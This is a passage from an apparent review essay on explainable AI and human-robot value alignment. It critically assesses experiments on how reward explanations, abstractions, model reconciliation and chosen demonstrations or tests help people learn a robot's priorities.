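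The experiment doesn't establish the stronger claim. The average gain in the proposal-only group was about 0.05 of the standard deviation of individual gains, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.28 to 0.37. If individual gains in tau had a standard deviation of 0.6, for example, the interval would run from about −0.17 to 0.22, and a gain at the upper end would put 11 percentage points more pairs in the right order.

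Under the same assumption, a real average gain of 0.1 per game would have passed the significance test only about one time in six. If commanders kept gaining at that rate, their total gain would be 0.5 after five games. Yuan and colleagues tested one game of about 21 minutes, although they suggest that people and robots could build common ground over several games with different missions and maps.

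An average also can't show what happened to any particular belief. If ten commanders stopped thinking that the scouts put gold first and ten others started to think so, the group's average might not move. To show that a misconception persists, researchers would have to find commanders who held it early on and check their later answers. Each commander gave about eight slider answers that researchers could track this way.

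A misconception that lasted the whole game could have two causes. The proposals may have contained no evidence against it, as when a delivery robot takes the same two-step detour on every map, or the commander may have missed the evidence they contained. To tell which, researchers could calculate what an ideal observer would have concluded from the same proposals. If the ideal observer's estimate improved and the commanders' did not, more practice or better attention might help the commanders. If neither improved, more games of the same kind would probably not help. The calculation would be difficult because it requires knowing which plans the scouts considered and rejected.

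The result also applies to only one kind of interaction. The scouts didn't choose their proposals to teach, and the commanders couldn't set up a revealing situation or ask what a scout would do in one. We can therefore conclude little from the commanders' poor progress about robots that act in order to teach, or about users who can run their own tests.

The experiment also does not show what explanations can do without interaction, because everyone who read explanations played the game. Commanders might have done just as well by reading the scouts' messages without judging any routes, or they might have needed to see the routes to make sense of the messages. A fourth group that received only the messages would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

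The full explanations may also have told the commanders part of the answer by describing how the scouts' values were changing. Being told is a good way for a user to learn a robot's priorities, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test whether the commanders could also predict what the scouts would do on a new map.

Full explanations also took more time. The average round lasted about 81 seconds in the proposal-only group, 82 in the brief group and 120 in the full group. The full group may have understood the scouts better partly because they spent about 50% more time on each round. Extra time can't explain the benefits of brief explanations, which doubled the scouts' average tau but added only about a second per round.

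The experiment is good evidence that people working with these scouts for one game ended up with better estimates when they received full explanations. It is moderate evidence that the explanations themselves improved the commanders' understanding of the scouts, because copying can explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. It doesn't show that any misconception was permanent.

### Later work and the public data

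Yuan and colleagues published their data as *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022). Researchers should be able to use it to restore the outliers, look separately at the pairs that the scouts had in the wrong order, and follow individual misconceptions through the game. No such reanalysis or replication seems to have appeared. The 2022 article is still the newest paper on explainable AI listed on Yixin Zhu's website.

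The team planned to let users ask the scouts what they would do in other circumstances, and to test whether better alignment improves performance on the task. The second plan is a reminder that the original experiment doesn't show whether the commanders' better estimates helped them complete the mission. Yuan and Zhu (2023), in *Communicative Learning*, took the research in a more theoretical direction. They propose a general framework that treats machine learning as communication between a teacher and a student, and the article doesn't repeat the experiment. (The second author is Song-Chun Zhu, who led the scout project.)

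The experiments by Bhat and colleagues are related but can't serve as a replication, because they varied whether the robot learned and adopted the player's values, not whether it explained itself. Players also had no assigned mission and were free to set their own balance between health and time. Bhat and colleagues write that the scout game showed evidence of people and robots learning each other's values. Like BIGAI's summary, this leaves out the group that received no explanations and did not detectably learn.

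In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) checked eight studies of robots and human mental states against seven criteria for evaluating explanations. The scout experiment met five, as did one other study, and none met more. It did not meet the criteria for coverage (whether the robot can produce an explanation in every relevant case) and fidelity (whether the explanation truthfully reflects how the robot made its decision).

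The checklist is rough. Bauer and colleagues counted a study as having tested the consistency of its explanations if it had at least 100 participants, but sample size is a poor measure of the explanations themselves. Their point about fidelity is more important, because an explanation that misrepresents a robot's reasons could give users a false picture of its values. This risk was probably small in the scout game, because the planning program supplied the facts in the messages. Yuan and colleagues also scored the commanders against the scouts' actual weights, so explanations that were badly wrong about those weights should have lowered the scores.

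## Which kinds of explanation improve a user's estimate

The full explanations in the scout game mixed several kinds of information, so the experiment can't show which kind helped the commanders most. A robot can state all its weights, state only some, group its goals under broader headings, show what each goal contributed to a decision, or correct only the user's misconceptions. These messages differ in how much reasoning they leave to the user and how much effort they take to read.

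### What the user receives and what is left to work out

In the table, the scout weights time at 0.40, bombs at 0.30, exploration at 0.20 and resources at 0.10, and it chooses between the same Routes A and B as before. The messages are invented.

| Kind of explanation | What the user receives | What the user must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Time 0.40, bombs 0.30, exploration 0.20, resources 0.10 | Which route these weights favour |
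| Some of the weights | Time 0.40, bombs 0.30 | How the other two goals share the remaining 0.30, and which route wins |
| Grouped goals | Speed and safety 0.70, discovery 0.30 | How each total divides between its two goals, and which route wins |
| Reward by component | Route A: 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.01; Route B: 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.02 | The weights behind these contributions |
| Correction | "Bombs matter more than you think" | How much more, and whether the other weights are right |

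A user can learn a lot from a partial list if it covers the right goals. Once the user knows that time has a weight of 0.40 and bombs 0.30, neither exploration nor resources can have more than 0.30, so only the order of those two is in doubt. If the scout gave only the weight on time, the user couldn't be sure that time came first, because another goal might have 0.55.

Grouping goals hides the trade-offs within each group. A scout with weights of 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 would have the same totals for "speed and safety" and "discovery" as the original scout, but it would choose Route A, which scores 0.63 to the detour's 0.51, while the original scout takes the detour. Time and bombs are therefore a poor pair to group when routes often trade one against the other.

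Users can easily mistake a value's contribution to a decision for its weight. Time has a larger weight than bombs, but on Route B it contributes 0.20 and bombs contribute 0.27, because the scout investigates bombs thoroughly on this route and saves little time. A user who knows that the route scores 0.5 on time saved can divide 0.20 by 0.5 to get the weight, 0.40. Without that score, the user can see why the scout chose this route but not how it would choose on another map.

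### Stating the weights or grouping the goals

In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanations in experiments. They varied the number of features in the reward function and measured how well people understood it and how much effort it took them.

Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. As the number of features increased, workload rose and understanding worsened. People also reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the reward information. In the most complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better user ratings.

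As in the scout game, people who had just read the weights could answer questions about them by repeating what they had read. They would still know the robot's priorities, so the remaining problems are how much of this information people can take in and whether they can use it.

Sanneman's follow-up experiments also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many robots they worked with. The results suggest a trade-off between giving complete information and limiting workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but they had to suit the task, the situation and the user. People also rated larger teams of robots more favourably than smaller ones. Sanneman takes this as a sign that several simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few complicated ones. That benefit may not extend to the scouts, since they plan as a team.

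### How much a grouping loses

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) quantify this trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They measure a grouping's *complexity*, the amount of information it keeps about the original cases, and its *distortion*, the average squared error in predicting each case's reward from its group. As an invented example, suppose four equally likely map squares are worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.

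| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All four squares together | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1 | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| Every square separate | 2 bits | 0 |

Two well-chosen groups lose almost nothing, while two badly chosen groups are no better than a single one. An existing method called the *information bottleneck* finds good groupings automatically by maximising

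I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X stands for the original features, Y for the reward and Z for the group. I(Y; Z) measures how much information the group gives about the reward, and I(X; Z) is the complexity. β (unrelated to the β in the noisily rational model) sets the penalty on complexity, so a larger β produces fewer and broader groups.

To test whether these quantities predict how people cope, Sanneman and colleagues showed online participants two 5 × 5 grids in which every square had a reward between −1 and 1. The rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square on one grid and were random on the other. Participants saw each grid as a heat map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps followed the rewards, while others deliberately used an irrelevant pattern, such as vertical strips, so that distortion could be high even when complexity was high.

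Participants then ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would collect the most reward. The path was scored by regret, as Sanneman and Shah had proposed earlier. The ranking score was the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number of distinct comparisons in either. If a participant ranked four features and put five of the six pairs in the right order, the score would be 5/7, or 0.71. Participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental workload.

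The table shows the correlations for the 45 people whose data the researchers analysed.

| | Random rewards | Rewards falling with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined both grids and accounted for differences between individuals, all three relationships were significant. In a second experiment, 45 other people collected coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were. Less distortion was again associated with better rankings, and more complexity with more work, but the researchers did not detect a link between less distortion and better paths. The displays were more complicated in this experiment, and Sanneman and colleagues conclude that designers must be careful how they present abstractions.

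The correlation of −0.97 is not very surprising, because participants had no other source of information and so couldn't rank rewards that the map had merged. The weaker correlations with the path scores are more interesting, because they suggest that something besides missing information limited how well people could use an explanation.

### Reward broken down by component

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, compared explanations of single decisions with only watching behaviour. They built a strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank repeatedly chose which object to attack in the four quarters of a map. The tank gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. A large enemy fort was worth more than a small one but also did more damage to the tank.

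The AI had learned over 30,000 games to predict the future points from each possible attack. It made a separate prediction for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and destruction of friendly ones, and chose the attack with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

where s is the situation, a is the attack, and each Q is a prediction of future points. *Reward bars* displayed the six parts side by side for each attack. *Saliency maps* showed which objects the predictions depended on. To make them, the program altered one object at a time, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and recorded how much each prediction changed.

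The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course and were not majoring in computer science. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the tank's target before seeing what it did. One group saw only the behaviour and the score, while the others also saw reward bars, saliency maps or both. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the AI made its decisions. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly on whether they included that the AI acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies and not friends, and preferred large, healthy targets.

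Only the participants who saw both bars and maps scored significantly higher than those who saw just the behaviour. As with the gains in the scout game, this doesn't establish that both together were better than bars alone. Participants who saw both also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and in some situations they predicted the tank's next action worse than every other group. They had a lot to look at, since the program produced 35 map images for every possible attack, five for each of the six bars and five for the total.

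The experiment is only partial evidence about values, because a participant could earn full marks without knowing how much damage to a friendly fort the AI would accept in exchange for destroying an enemy one, the kind of trade-off that weights describe. It still makes sense that the combination would help a user infer values, since the bars show what the AI expects to gain and the maps show what it has taken into account. A commander who sees a scout walk past a bomb needs both to tell whether the scout gave the bomb little weight or failed to notice it.

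### Correcting only what the plan requires

All the explanations so far are the same for every user. *Model reconciliation* starts instead from what a particular user believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, objected to robots that justify a plan only in terms of their own model, because a plan that is clearly best in the robot's model may look foolish in the user's. Their method looks for the smallest correction that would make the plan look best to the user as well:

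1. The program writes the robot's model and the user's model as lists of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, causes and costs.
2. It works out the best plan in the user's model. If the robot's plan is already as good as any other, no explanation is necessary.
3. Otherwise it tries changes to the user's model. Every change has to bring one fact into line with the robot's model.
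4. It stops at the smallest set of changes that makes the robot's plan optimal, and presents that set to the user.

In symbols, if π* is the robot's plan and M̂ is the user's model after the changes, the explanation is *complete* when

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where the left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the changed model and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in it.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block and drive off, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. The smallest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. Once the user knows this, the robot's plan looks best to them, although they still know nothing about the torso.

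The remaining gap can make the robot's plan look wrong again later. If the user learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to leave out a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true information can overturn it in this way. Monotonic explanations are longer, and the safest, a list of every difference between the two models, may be much too long to read.

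For values, the main limitation is that an explanation can justify a plan without giving the user the true weights. For example, the user who believes that the delivery robot gives mud a weight of ten steps might see it drive through a patch instead of making a four-step detour. In Chakraborti and colleagues' version, an explanation replaces a wrong weight with the true one, so the user would learn that the weight is three steps. But knowing that it is less than four is enough to see why crossing is the best choice. A user who hears only this and settles on one step will wrongly expect the robot to cross mud to avoid a two-step detour.

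The method can also miss an error altogether. A commander might have the scout's weights exactly backwards, with 0.10 on time, 0.20 on bombs, 0.30 on exploration and 0.40 on resources. With these weights Route B scores 0.46 and Route A 0.26, so the commander expects the scout to take Route B, the detour, and it does. Kendall's tau is −1, but the method gives no explanation because the plan already looks best to the commander.

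Robots can also avoid the need for explanations by choosing plans that the user expects, even if these are slightly worse by the robot's own standards. Chakraborti and colleagues call this being *explicable*. It may make work smoother, but it is bad for the user's picture of the robot's values. A delivery robot that took the four-step detour to avoid surprising its user would give the user evidence for their mistaken belief.

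A correct account of a robot's values may still leave out why it acts as it does. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, describe a robot whose only goal is to reach a flag safely in as few moves as possible. Its designer wants the robot and its operator to pass some advertisements, so the designer starts the robot facing left and blocks the other convenient route with boxes. Explaining the robot's width and the narrow passages would justify its path. Caglar and colleagues add a second explanation, which shows that every optimal path now passes the advertisements and identifies which of the designer's choices would have to be different for the robot to avoid them.

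### Finding out what the user believes

The original form of model reconciliation assumes that the robot already has the user's model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, calls that a strong assumption and describes ways to relax it, such as working with incomplete information about the user or learning from their feedback which explanations are adequate. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes correcting the user's model over several rounds. The user proposes a plan, the system explains why it can't work, and the user revises their model and tries again until they have no plans left. This method corrects beliefs about what is physically possible, but users could similarly reveal their beliefs about the robot's values by suggesting routes.

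In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) built a robot that infers which part of the reward a person is missing. Their method assumes that people act sensibly on what they know, so a poor move suggests that they are missing information. In a simple example, one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100, so someone who heads for the 10 points probably doesn't know about the 100.

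The robot compares versions of the reward function that leave out different parts and finds the one that best explains the person's moves. It then simulates how the person would continue. If the simulation ends badly, the robot repeats it, restoring one missing part at a time, and tells the person about the part that helps most. Speaking up interrupts the work, so the robot does it only when it expects the correction to be worth the interruption.

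Tabrez and colleagues tried this with 26 people, who worked with a robot arm to fill a 6 × 6 board with coloured blocks. No two blocks of the same colour could share a row or touch, even diagonally. When a participant was about to make a move that would ruin the game, the robot warned them. It told one group only that the move would lead to failure, and it also told the other group which rule the move would eventually break. Participants who made no such mistakes received no warnings and formed a third group.

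Eight of 10 games ended in failure when the robot only gave a warning, compared with 2 of 10 when it also gave its reason. The numbers are small, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Tabrez and colleagues had not expected this difference, because both kinds of warning came early enough to save the game. Participants' comments suggest that warnings without a reason failed more often because people often didn't believe the robot.

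So the experiment is better evidence that reasons persuade people than that reasons correct their beliefs about someone's values. The participants had already learned the rules and solved test puzzles about them, but they couldn't foresee which rule a move would break. The rewards were also the game's, not the robot's, and nobody asked participants afterwards what they thought the rewards were.

Two further limits matter for values. The method looks only for rewards that the person doesn't know about, so it would not detect one that the person wrongly believes exists, such as a reward for the scouts avoiding damage to themselves. The number of reward functions to compare doubles with each additional part, from 16 for four parts to more than a million for twenty.

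Kraske and colleagues (2023) deal with weights more directly in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*. They use differences between the user's decisions and the algorithm's to estimate the weights the user has in mind, so that an explanation can address the discrepancy. Different weights can lead to the same decision, so a robot that does this faces the same difficulty as a user who tries to infer a robot's weights by watching it.

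The disagreement may come from different beliefs about the task or the world rather than different values. *Expectation Alignment* explains badly specified objectives in terms of the user's beliefs about the AI system, and uses the reward the user specified to infer how they expected it to behave. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) extends this to goals that a user never states because they understand the task differently from the robot. For example, an office worker who believes that every route to the archive passes the post room may not think to ask the robot to stop there. When the robot takes another corridor, it may seem not to care about the post, and a list of its weights wouldn't reveal that the worker was wrong about the routes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) also addresses cases where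 the user and the robot disagree about the state of the world.

### From knowing the weights to predicting behaviour

A user who knows every weight may still predict the robot badly, because the user must also know each plan's features and plan well enough to find the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues state that their method assumes a user who can plan as well as the robot.

Even specialists can struggle to judge a reward function by reading it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked 11 people who work with reinforcement learning to choose the reward functions that would lead to better behaviour. When they saw only the reward functions, six did no better than random choice. Participants did significantly better, and found the task easier, when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of possible behaviours agreed with a person's. However, three participants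 chose perfectly from the reward functions alone, and did so faster than when they also had the score and a visual display. Choosing a function that will train a good agent is probably harder than predicting the behaviour of a robot whose weights are already fixed, so these results may exaggerate the problem for ordinary users.

Similarly, people in the coloured-sample experiment ranked the features better when the explanation lost less information, but they didn't detectably choose better paths. In the strategy game, the players who saw the most complete explanation sometimes made the worst predictions. To help users foresee its actions, a robot may therefore have to show them not only its weights but also some of their consequences.

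Demonstrations could do this, and they could also fill the gaps in an incomplete explanation. Suppose the scout tells the user only that time and bombs together have a weight of 0.70 and that exploration and resources share the other 0.30. Time could then have any weight from 0 to 0.70. If the user also sees the scout choose Route B over Route A, and knows the features of both, the half-space constraint from this choice limits time's weight to at most 0.50, so bombs must have at least 0.20. A user who already knows the exact weights would learn nothing new about the scout's values from this choice, but would see an example of how the scout applies them.

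The evidence is less clear on how much demonstrations add in practice. Anderson and colleagues showed the tank's behaviour to every group, so they can't separate the effect of the bars alone from the combined effect of the bars and the behaviour. Sanneman and colleagues tested people on heat maps alone. An experiment could settle the question by giving some users the weights, some a set of demonstrations and some both, then asking all of them to predict the robot's choices on maps they had never seen.

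## Demonstrations, tests and questions chosen to correct the user

A robot can choose its behaviour to teach the person watching. The scouts never proposed a route for this purpose, and the delivery robot that took ten identical detours was only delivering packages. A robot that estimates what the user believes can look for situations in which the user would predict the wrong action, and then show them what it does. This gives users their best chance of learning a robot's weights without reading them.

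Demonstrations may also help users who already know the weights but find it hard to predict behaviour from them. Lee and colleagues add that some features, such as aggressiveness in driving, are hard to define. They cite a 2020 study by Sukkerd and colleagues suggesting that people understand a robot's behaviour better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

### How a robot chooses what to show

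The program in the 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues starts with a region of possible weights, which contains everything the user might believe given what they have seen so far. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a sample of weights from the region.
2. For every map it could show, it works out which path a user with each of these beliefs would expect.
3. It compares the expected paths with the robot's actual path. Each mismatch gives a half-space constraint that would rule out part of the region.
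4. It shows the map that would shrink the region most, and updates the region.

The program stops when no remaining map would shrink the region.

In an invented example, a user thinks that the delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud equals 3, 5, 7 or 9 steps, and gives each value a probability of 25%. The true value is 3. The program can show one of four maps, each with a single patch of mud. The last two columns give the probability that the user assigns to the true value afterwards, first if the user assumes that the robot chooses perfectly and then if the user assumes that it chooses noisily, with β = 1.

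| Extra steps to avoid the mud | What the robot does | Values that predict something else | Belief in 3, perfect choice | Belief in 3, noisy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Takes the detour | None | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | Crosses the mud | 5, 7 and 9 | 100% | 69% |
| 6 | Crosses the mud | 7 and 9 | 50% | 48% |
| 8 | Crosses the mud | 9 | 33% | 34% |

The four-step map is the best choice for both users, but the program should stop there only for the first, who has nothing left to learn. The second user still sees a 31% chance of being wrong, and a second four-step map would raise their belief in the true value to 88%. A program that modeled this user as a perfect reasoner would stop too early.

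It might also pick examples that are too subtle, such as the pair of maps in which the robot takes an eight-step detour around three patches of mud but refuses a ten-step one. Someone who notices path lengths only roughly may think the robot made contradictory decisions on two similar maps.

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argued that people don't infer a robot's objectives exactly. They tried several approximate models of a human learner in a user study about autonomous driving. Examples chosen using some of these models made people better at anticipating what the car would do in new situations. Huang and colleagues published a journal version in 2019.

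However, an earlier workshop paper by Huang, Held and colleagues, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, found that even with an approximate model of the learner, the examples had to be varied enough to achieve good coverage. The 2017 paper calls for more research on how people extrapolate from examples. Lee and colleagues also point out that the method of Huang and colleagues depends heavily on its initial set of candidate beliefs, because it adjusts their probabilities but never changes the set.

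### Surprising demonstrations are harder to follow

A demonstration that contradicts what the user expects is the most informative, but the user also has to work out why they were wrong. In a 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues compared demonstrations chosen to differ from a person's likely expectations with those chosen by the standard algorithm, which considers only one-step changes to the robot's path. They recruited 216 people and analysed data from 212. Each person learned three games from five to seven demonstrations per game, then predicted the robot's path on six new maps. Abstract shapes replaced mud and other objects so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about them.

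| Difficulty of the new map | Correct paths after surprising demonstrations | Correct paths after standard demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 90% |
| High | 44% | 37% |

Overall, the two methods did equally well. Participants rated the surprising demonstrations as more mentally demanding and replayed them more often. Both sets of demonstrations narrowed the possible weights equally in theory, so the differences must come from how people learn, not from how much information they received.

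The loss on easy maps came entirely from one group. Half of the participants who saw surprising demonstrations learned about all the features at once, and they got only 75% of the easy maps right. The other half first learned how two features traded off and learned about the third later, and they got 91% right, the same as the best group with standard demonstrations. Introducing features gradually made no significant difference across the whole experiment, but it may matter when the demonstrations are surprising.

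### A teacher that tests the user

A fixed series of demonstrations moves on to the next topic whether or not the user understood the last one. In 2024, Lee and colleagues added tests so that the program could detect what each person had misunderstood and respond to it.

Their program represents the user's possible beliefs with a *particle filter*, a collection of candidate sets of weights called particles, each scored by how plausible it is that the user believes it. After a demonstration, particles that conflict with it lose score, and they lose more the further they are from the boundary of the half-space. Wrong test answers also change the scores. If the user draws a four-step detour where the robot would cross the mud, particles in which mud costs more than four steps gain score relative to the rest. Occasionally the program replaces unlikely particles with new ones close to the likelier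 ones, and if the user's answers conflict with nearly all the particles, it resets the whole collection.

The teaching then proceeds in lessons, each about a few related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud:

1. The program shows demonstrations that add one new constraint at a time.
2. The user predicts the robot's path on a new map, which looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting objects.
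3. If the prediction is wrong, the program shows how it differs from the correct path.
4. It then gives a simpler demonstration of the point the user missed, followed by another test.
5. If the user fails again, the program continues with tests and feedback until they succeed, and then starts the next lesson.

This design is based on two ideas from education. Learners do best with examples slightly beyond what they already understand, and taking a test improves learning as well as measuring it.

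Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people, excluded two, and divided the rest into three groups of 68. Everyone learned a delivery game and a harder game in which the robot could pick up a skateboard. The skateboard's value depended on how far away it was and how far the robot could then ride it. Participants knew from the start which features the reward function contained, so they only had to infer the weights. Afterwards, they predicted the robot's path on six unseen maps per game.

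| Group | Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Demonstrations selected in advance | 0.42 |
| Partial | Demonstrations, with a test and feedback after each lesson | 0.29 |
| Full | The same, with remedial demonstrations and tests | 0.24 |

The full group's regret was 43% lower than the open group's (p = 0.027). The partial group did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of tests with feedback from that of the remedial teaching.

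Most of the improvement came from the skateboard game, where average regret was 0.33 in the full group and 0.62 in the open group. The overall averages imply that regret in the delivery game was about 0.15 and 0.22, respectively. Lee and colleagues scale the delivery weights so that each step reduces the reward by about 0.21. If they measured regret on this scale, even the open group lost only about one step's worth of reward per map in the delivery game, the easier of the two, which left little to improve.

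Participants did not notice the benefit. The groups gave similar ratings for their understanding of the robot's strategy and for how much each demonstration or test had helped. In the skateboard game, the partial group found the teaching less usable than the open group did. Several people in the partial group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, and Lee and colleagues suspect that learning you are wrong without getting further help is frustrating.

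All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game. But the full version could continue for longer with people who were struggling without changing the median. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from this extra practice, though deciding who needs more practice is part of the method's purpose.

The comparison also leaves out two groups that would matter for a robot's user: people who learn from ordinary deliveries and people who read the weights, which are a short list of numbers. Even the open group saw carefully selected demonstrations. The experiment shows that responsive teaching beats a good fixed series, but not how either compares with reading the weights.

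### Showing the user wrong answers

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to improve this kind of teaching with a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils find and correct the error in a wrong solution. All participants saw the same demonstrations and received feedback on their tests. In each test, one group predicted the robot's path, and a second also explained its predictions in writing. A third saw an incorrect path, explained what was wrong with it, and then drew and explained the correct one. The incorrect paths came from the most common mistakes in the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues, so they represented real misconceptions.

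The study began with 39 people, and 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The results supported none of its six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in their correct predictions, their regret, the change in either score between the two tests, their ratings of how much the tests had helped, or the effort they reported.

Narayan nevertheless concludes that the findings suggest better retention among people who wrote explanations, because those two groups improved slightly by the second test while the other group got slightly worse. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct predictions and 0.23 for regret). But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test. Narayan estimates that a proper study would need at least 20 per group and perhaps 40.

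Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about how much each feature added to or subtracted from the reward, and one described "testing my theory of green's value". These 15 generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than the other 10, who mostly imitated earlier examples, restated the task or wrote something else. This fits the assumption that people infer a reward function from behaviour, although people who are good at such puzzles may also be more likely to reason this way.

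While piloting the study, Narayan also noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. The thesis gives no figures for this, but it could be a problem for any robot that chooses its messages by asking users what they found helpful, as the scouts did with their explanations. A test that confirms a true belief can give the user justified confidence. But a user with a false belief needs a test that contradicts it, and may rate that test low.

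### Whether feedback counts as an explanation

Feedback on a test shows the user the robot's path and that their prediction was wrong. It doesn't include a weight or a reason for the path, so it is not an explanation in the sense used so far. A user could get much the same information by guessing what the robot will do on its next delivery and then watching.

But closed-loop teaching also gives the user information that ordinary interaction doesn't. The participants first read a list of the features, which is an explanation of the robot's goals. Without it, they might have thought that the robot was avoiding shade instead of mud. The program also used the true weights to decide what to show. A user who realises this can learn from the choice itself, because the program probably chose a map with a four-step detour because the user was likely to be wrong about it. Remedial demonstrations serve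 the same purpose as the corrections in model reconciliation, but the user has to work out the correction from a path.

Participants are probably best described as having been told the features and having learned the weights by interaction. This makes the results more relevant to the scout game, whose commanders also knew all the goals and had to infer how important each one was. But in the scout game, the scouts' weights changed during play, their routes were chosen to serve the mission, not to teach the commander, and nobody corrected the commanders' slider answers. Any of these differences could help explain why people learned from behaviour in the other experiment but did not measurably do so in the scout game.

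### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot that is still learning a person's preferences can't demonstrate its final values, but its questions can show what it has learned so far. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has already learned to stack them, but not how high to carry them. To learn about height efficiently, it might ask the user to choose between a low path that stacks the dishes and a high path that leaves them scattered. The user will naturally think the robot is unsure about stacking too.

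Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by having the scouts propose their best plan instead of asking their most informative question. Habibian and colleagues looked for questions that would serve both purposes. They assume that users expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) is proportional to exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ lists the average of each feature across question Q's options, and σ lists how much each feature varies between them. The robot's knowledge, z, has the same form, listing the feature values it would aim for and its uncertainty about each.

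In their example, the robot aims for a stacking distance of 0 with no uncertainty, and a height of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Suppose it offers two paths that both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8. The stacking distance then has an average of 0 and a variation of 0, and the height has an average of 0.5 and a variation of 0.3. These match z exactly, so the expression equals 1. If the high path also misses the stack by 1, the average and variation in stacking distance both rise to 0.5. The expression falls to exp(−0.5), or 0.61, so the question represents the robot's knowledge less well. Both questions contrast the same two heights, but only the first shows that the robot knows about stacking.

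The robot picks the question with the highest sum of two terms: the information it expects to gain from the answer, and how strongly the question would lead the user to believe in the true z. As the robot learns, it expects to gain less information from any answer, so it increasingly chooses questions that inform the user.

In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions chosen only to reveal what it knew, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. Two small experiments with a real robot arm compared questions chosen only to help the robot learn with questions chosen both to help it learn and to reveal what it knew. In the first experiment, 10 people rated the combined questions as easier and more revealing, and they were about equally satisfied with what the robot learned from each kind.

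The second experiment, with 10 other people, measured what users understood. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, but let it learn where to put the cup. After twelve questions chosen only for information, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of their preferences. After twelve combined questions, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. This result is especially useful because people couldn't score well by assuming that the robot had learned what they wanted, as they could in the scout game.

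In the other task, participants could stop answering questions once they thought the robot was ready to work alone. The robot was typically ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six when they were asked the combined questions, but they answered all twelve of the purely informative ones without ever declaring the robot ready.

Habibian and colleagues also ran simulations in which users learned no more about the robot from informative questions than from random ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with people, because the simulated users interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them. However, the experiments with people involved only two or three preferences at a time.

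### Users who ask, and robots that steer the user's learning

Users can also request particular demonstrations. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) found that this kind of interactive teaching can shorten the time people need to form an accurate mental model, and that people prefer it to teaching without interaction. According to Lee and colleagues, the best results came from combining demonstrations chosen by the user with others chosen by the program. This makes sense because each has information the other lacks. The user knows which situations seem puzzling, but can't request a demonstration to correct a mistake they don't suspect.

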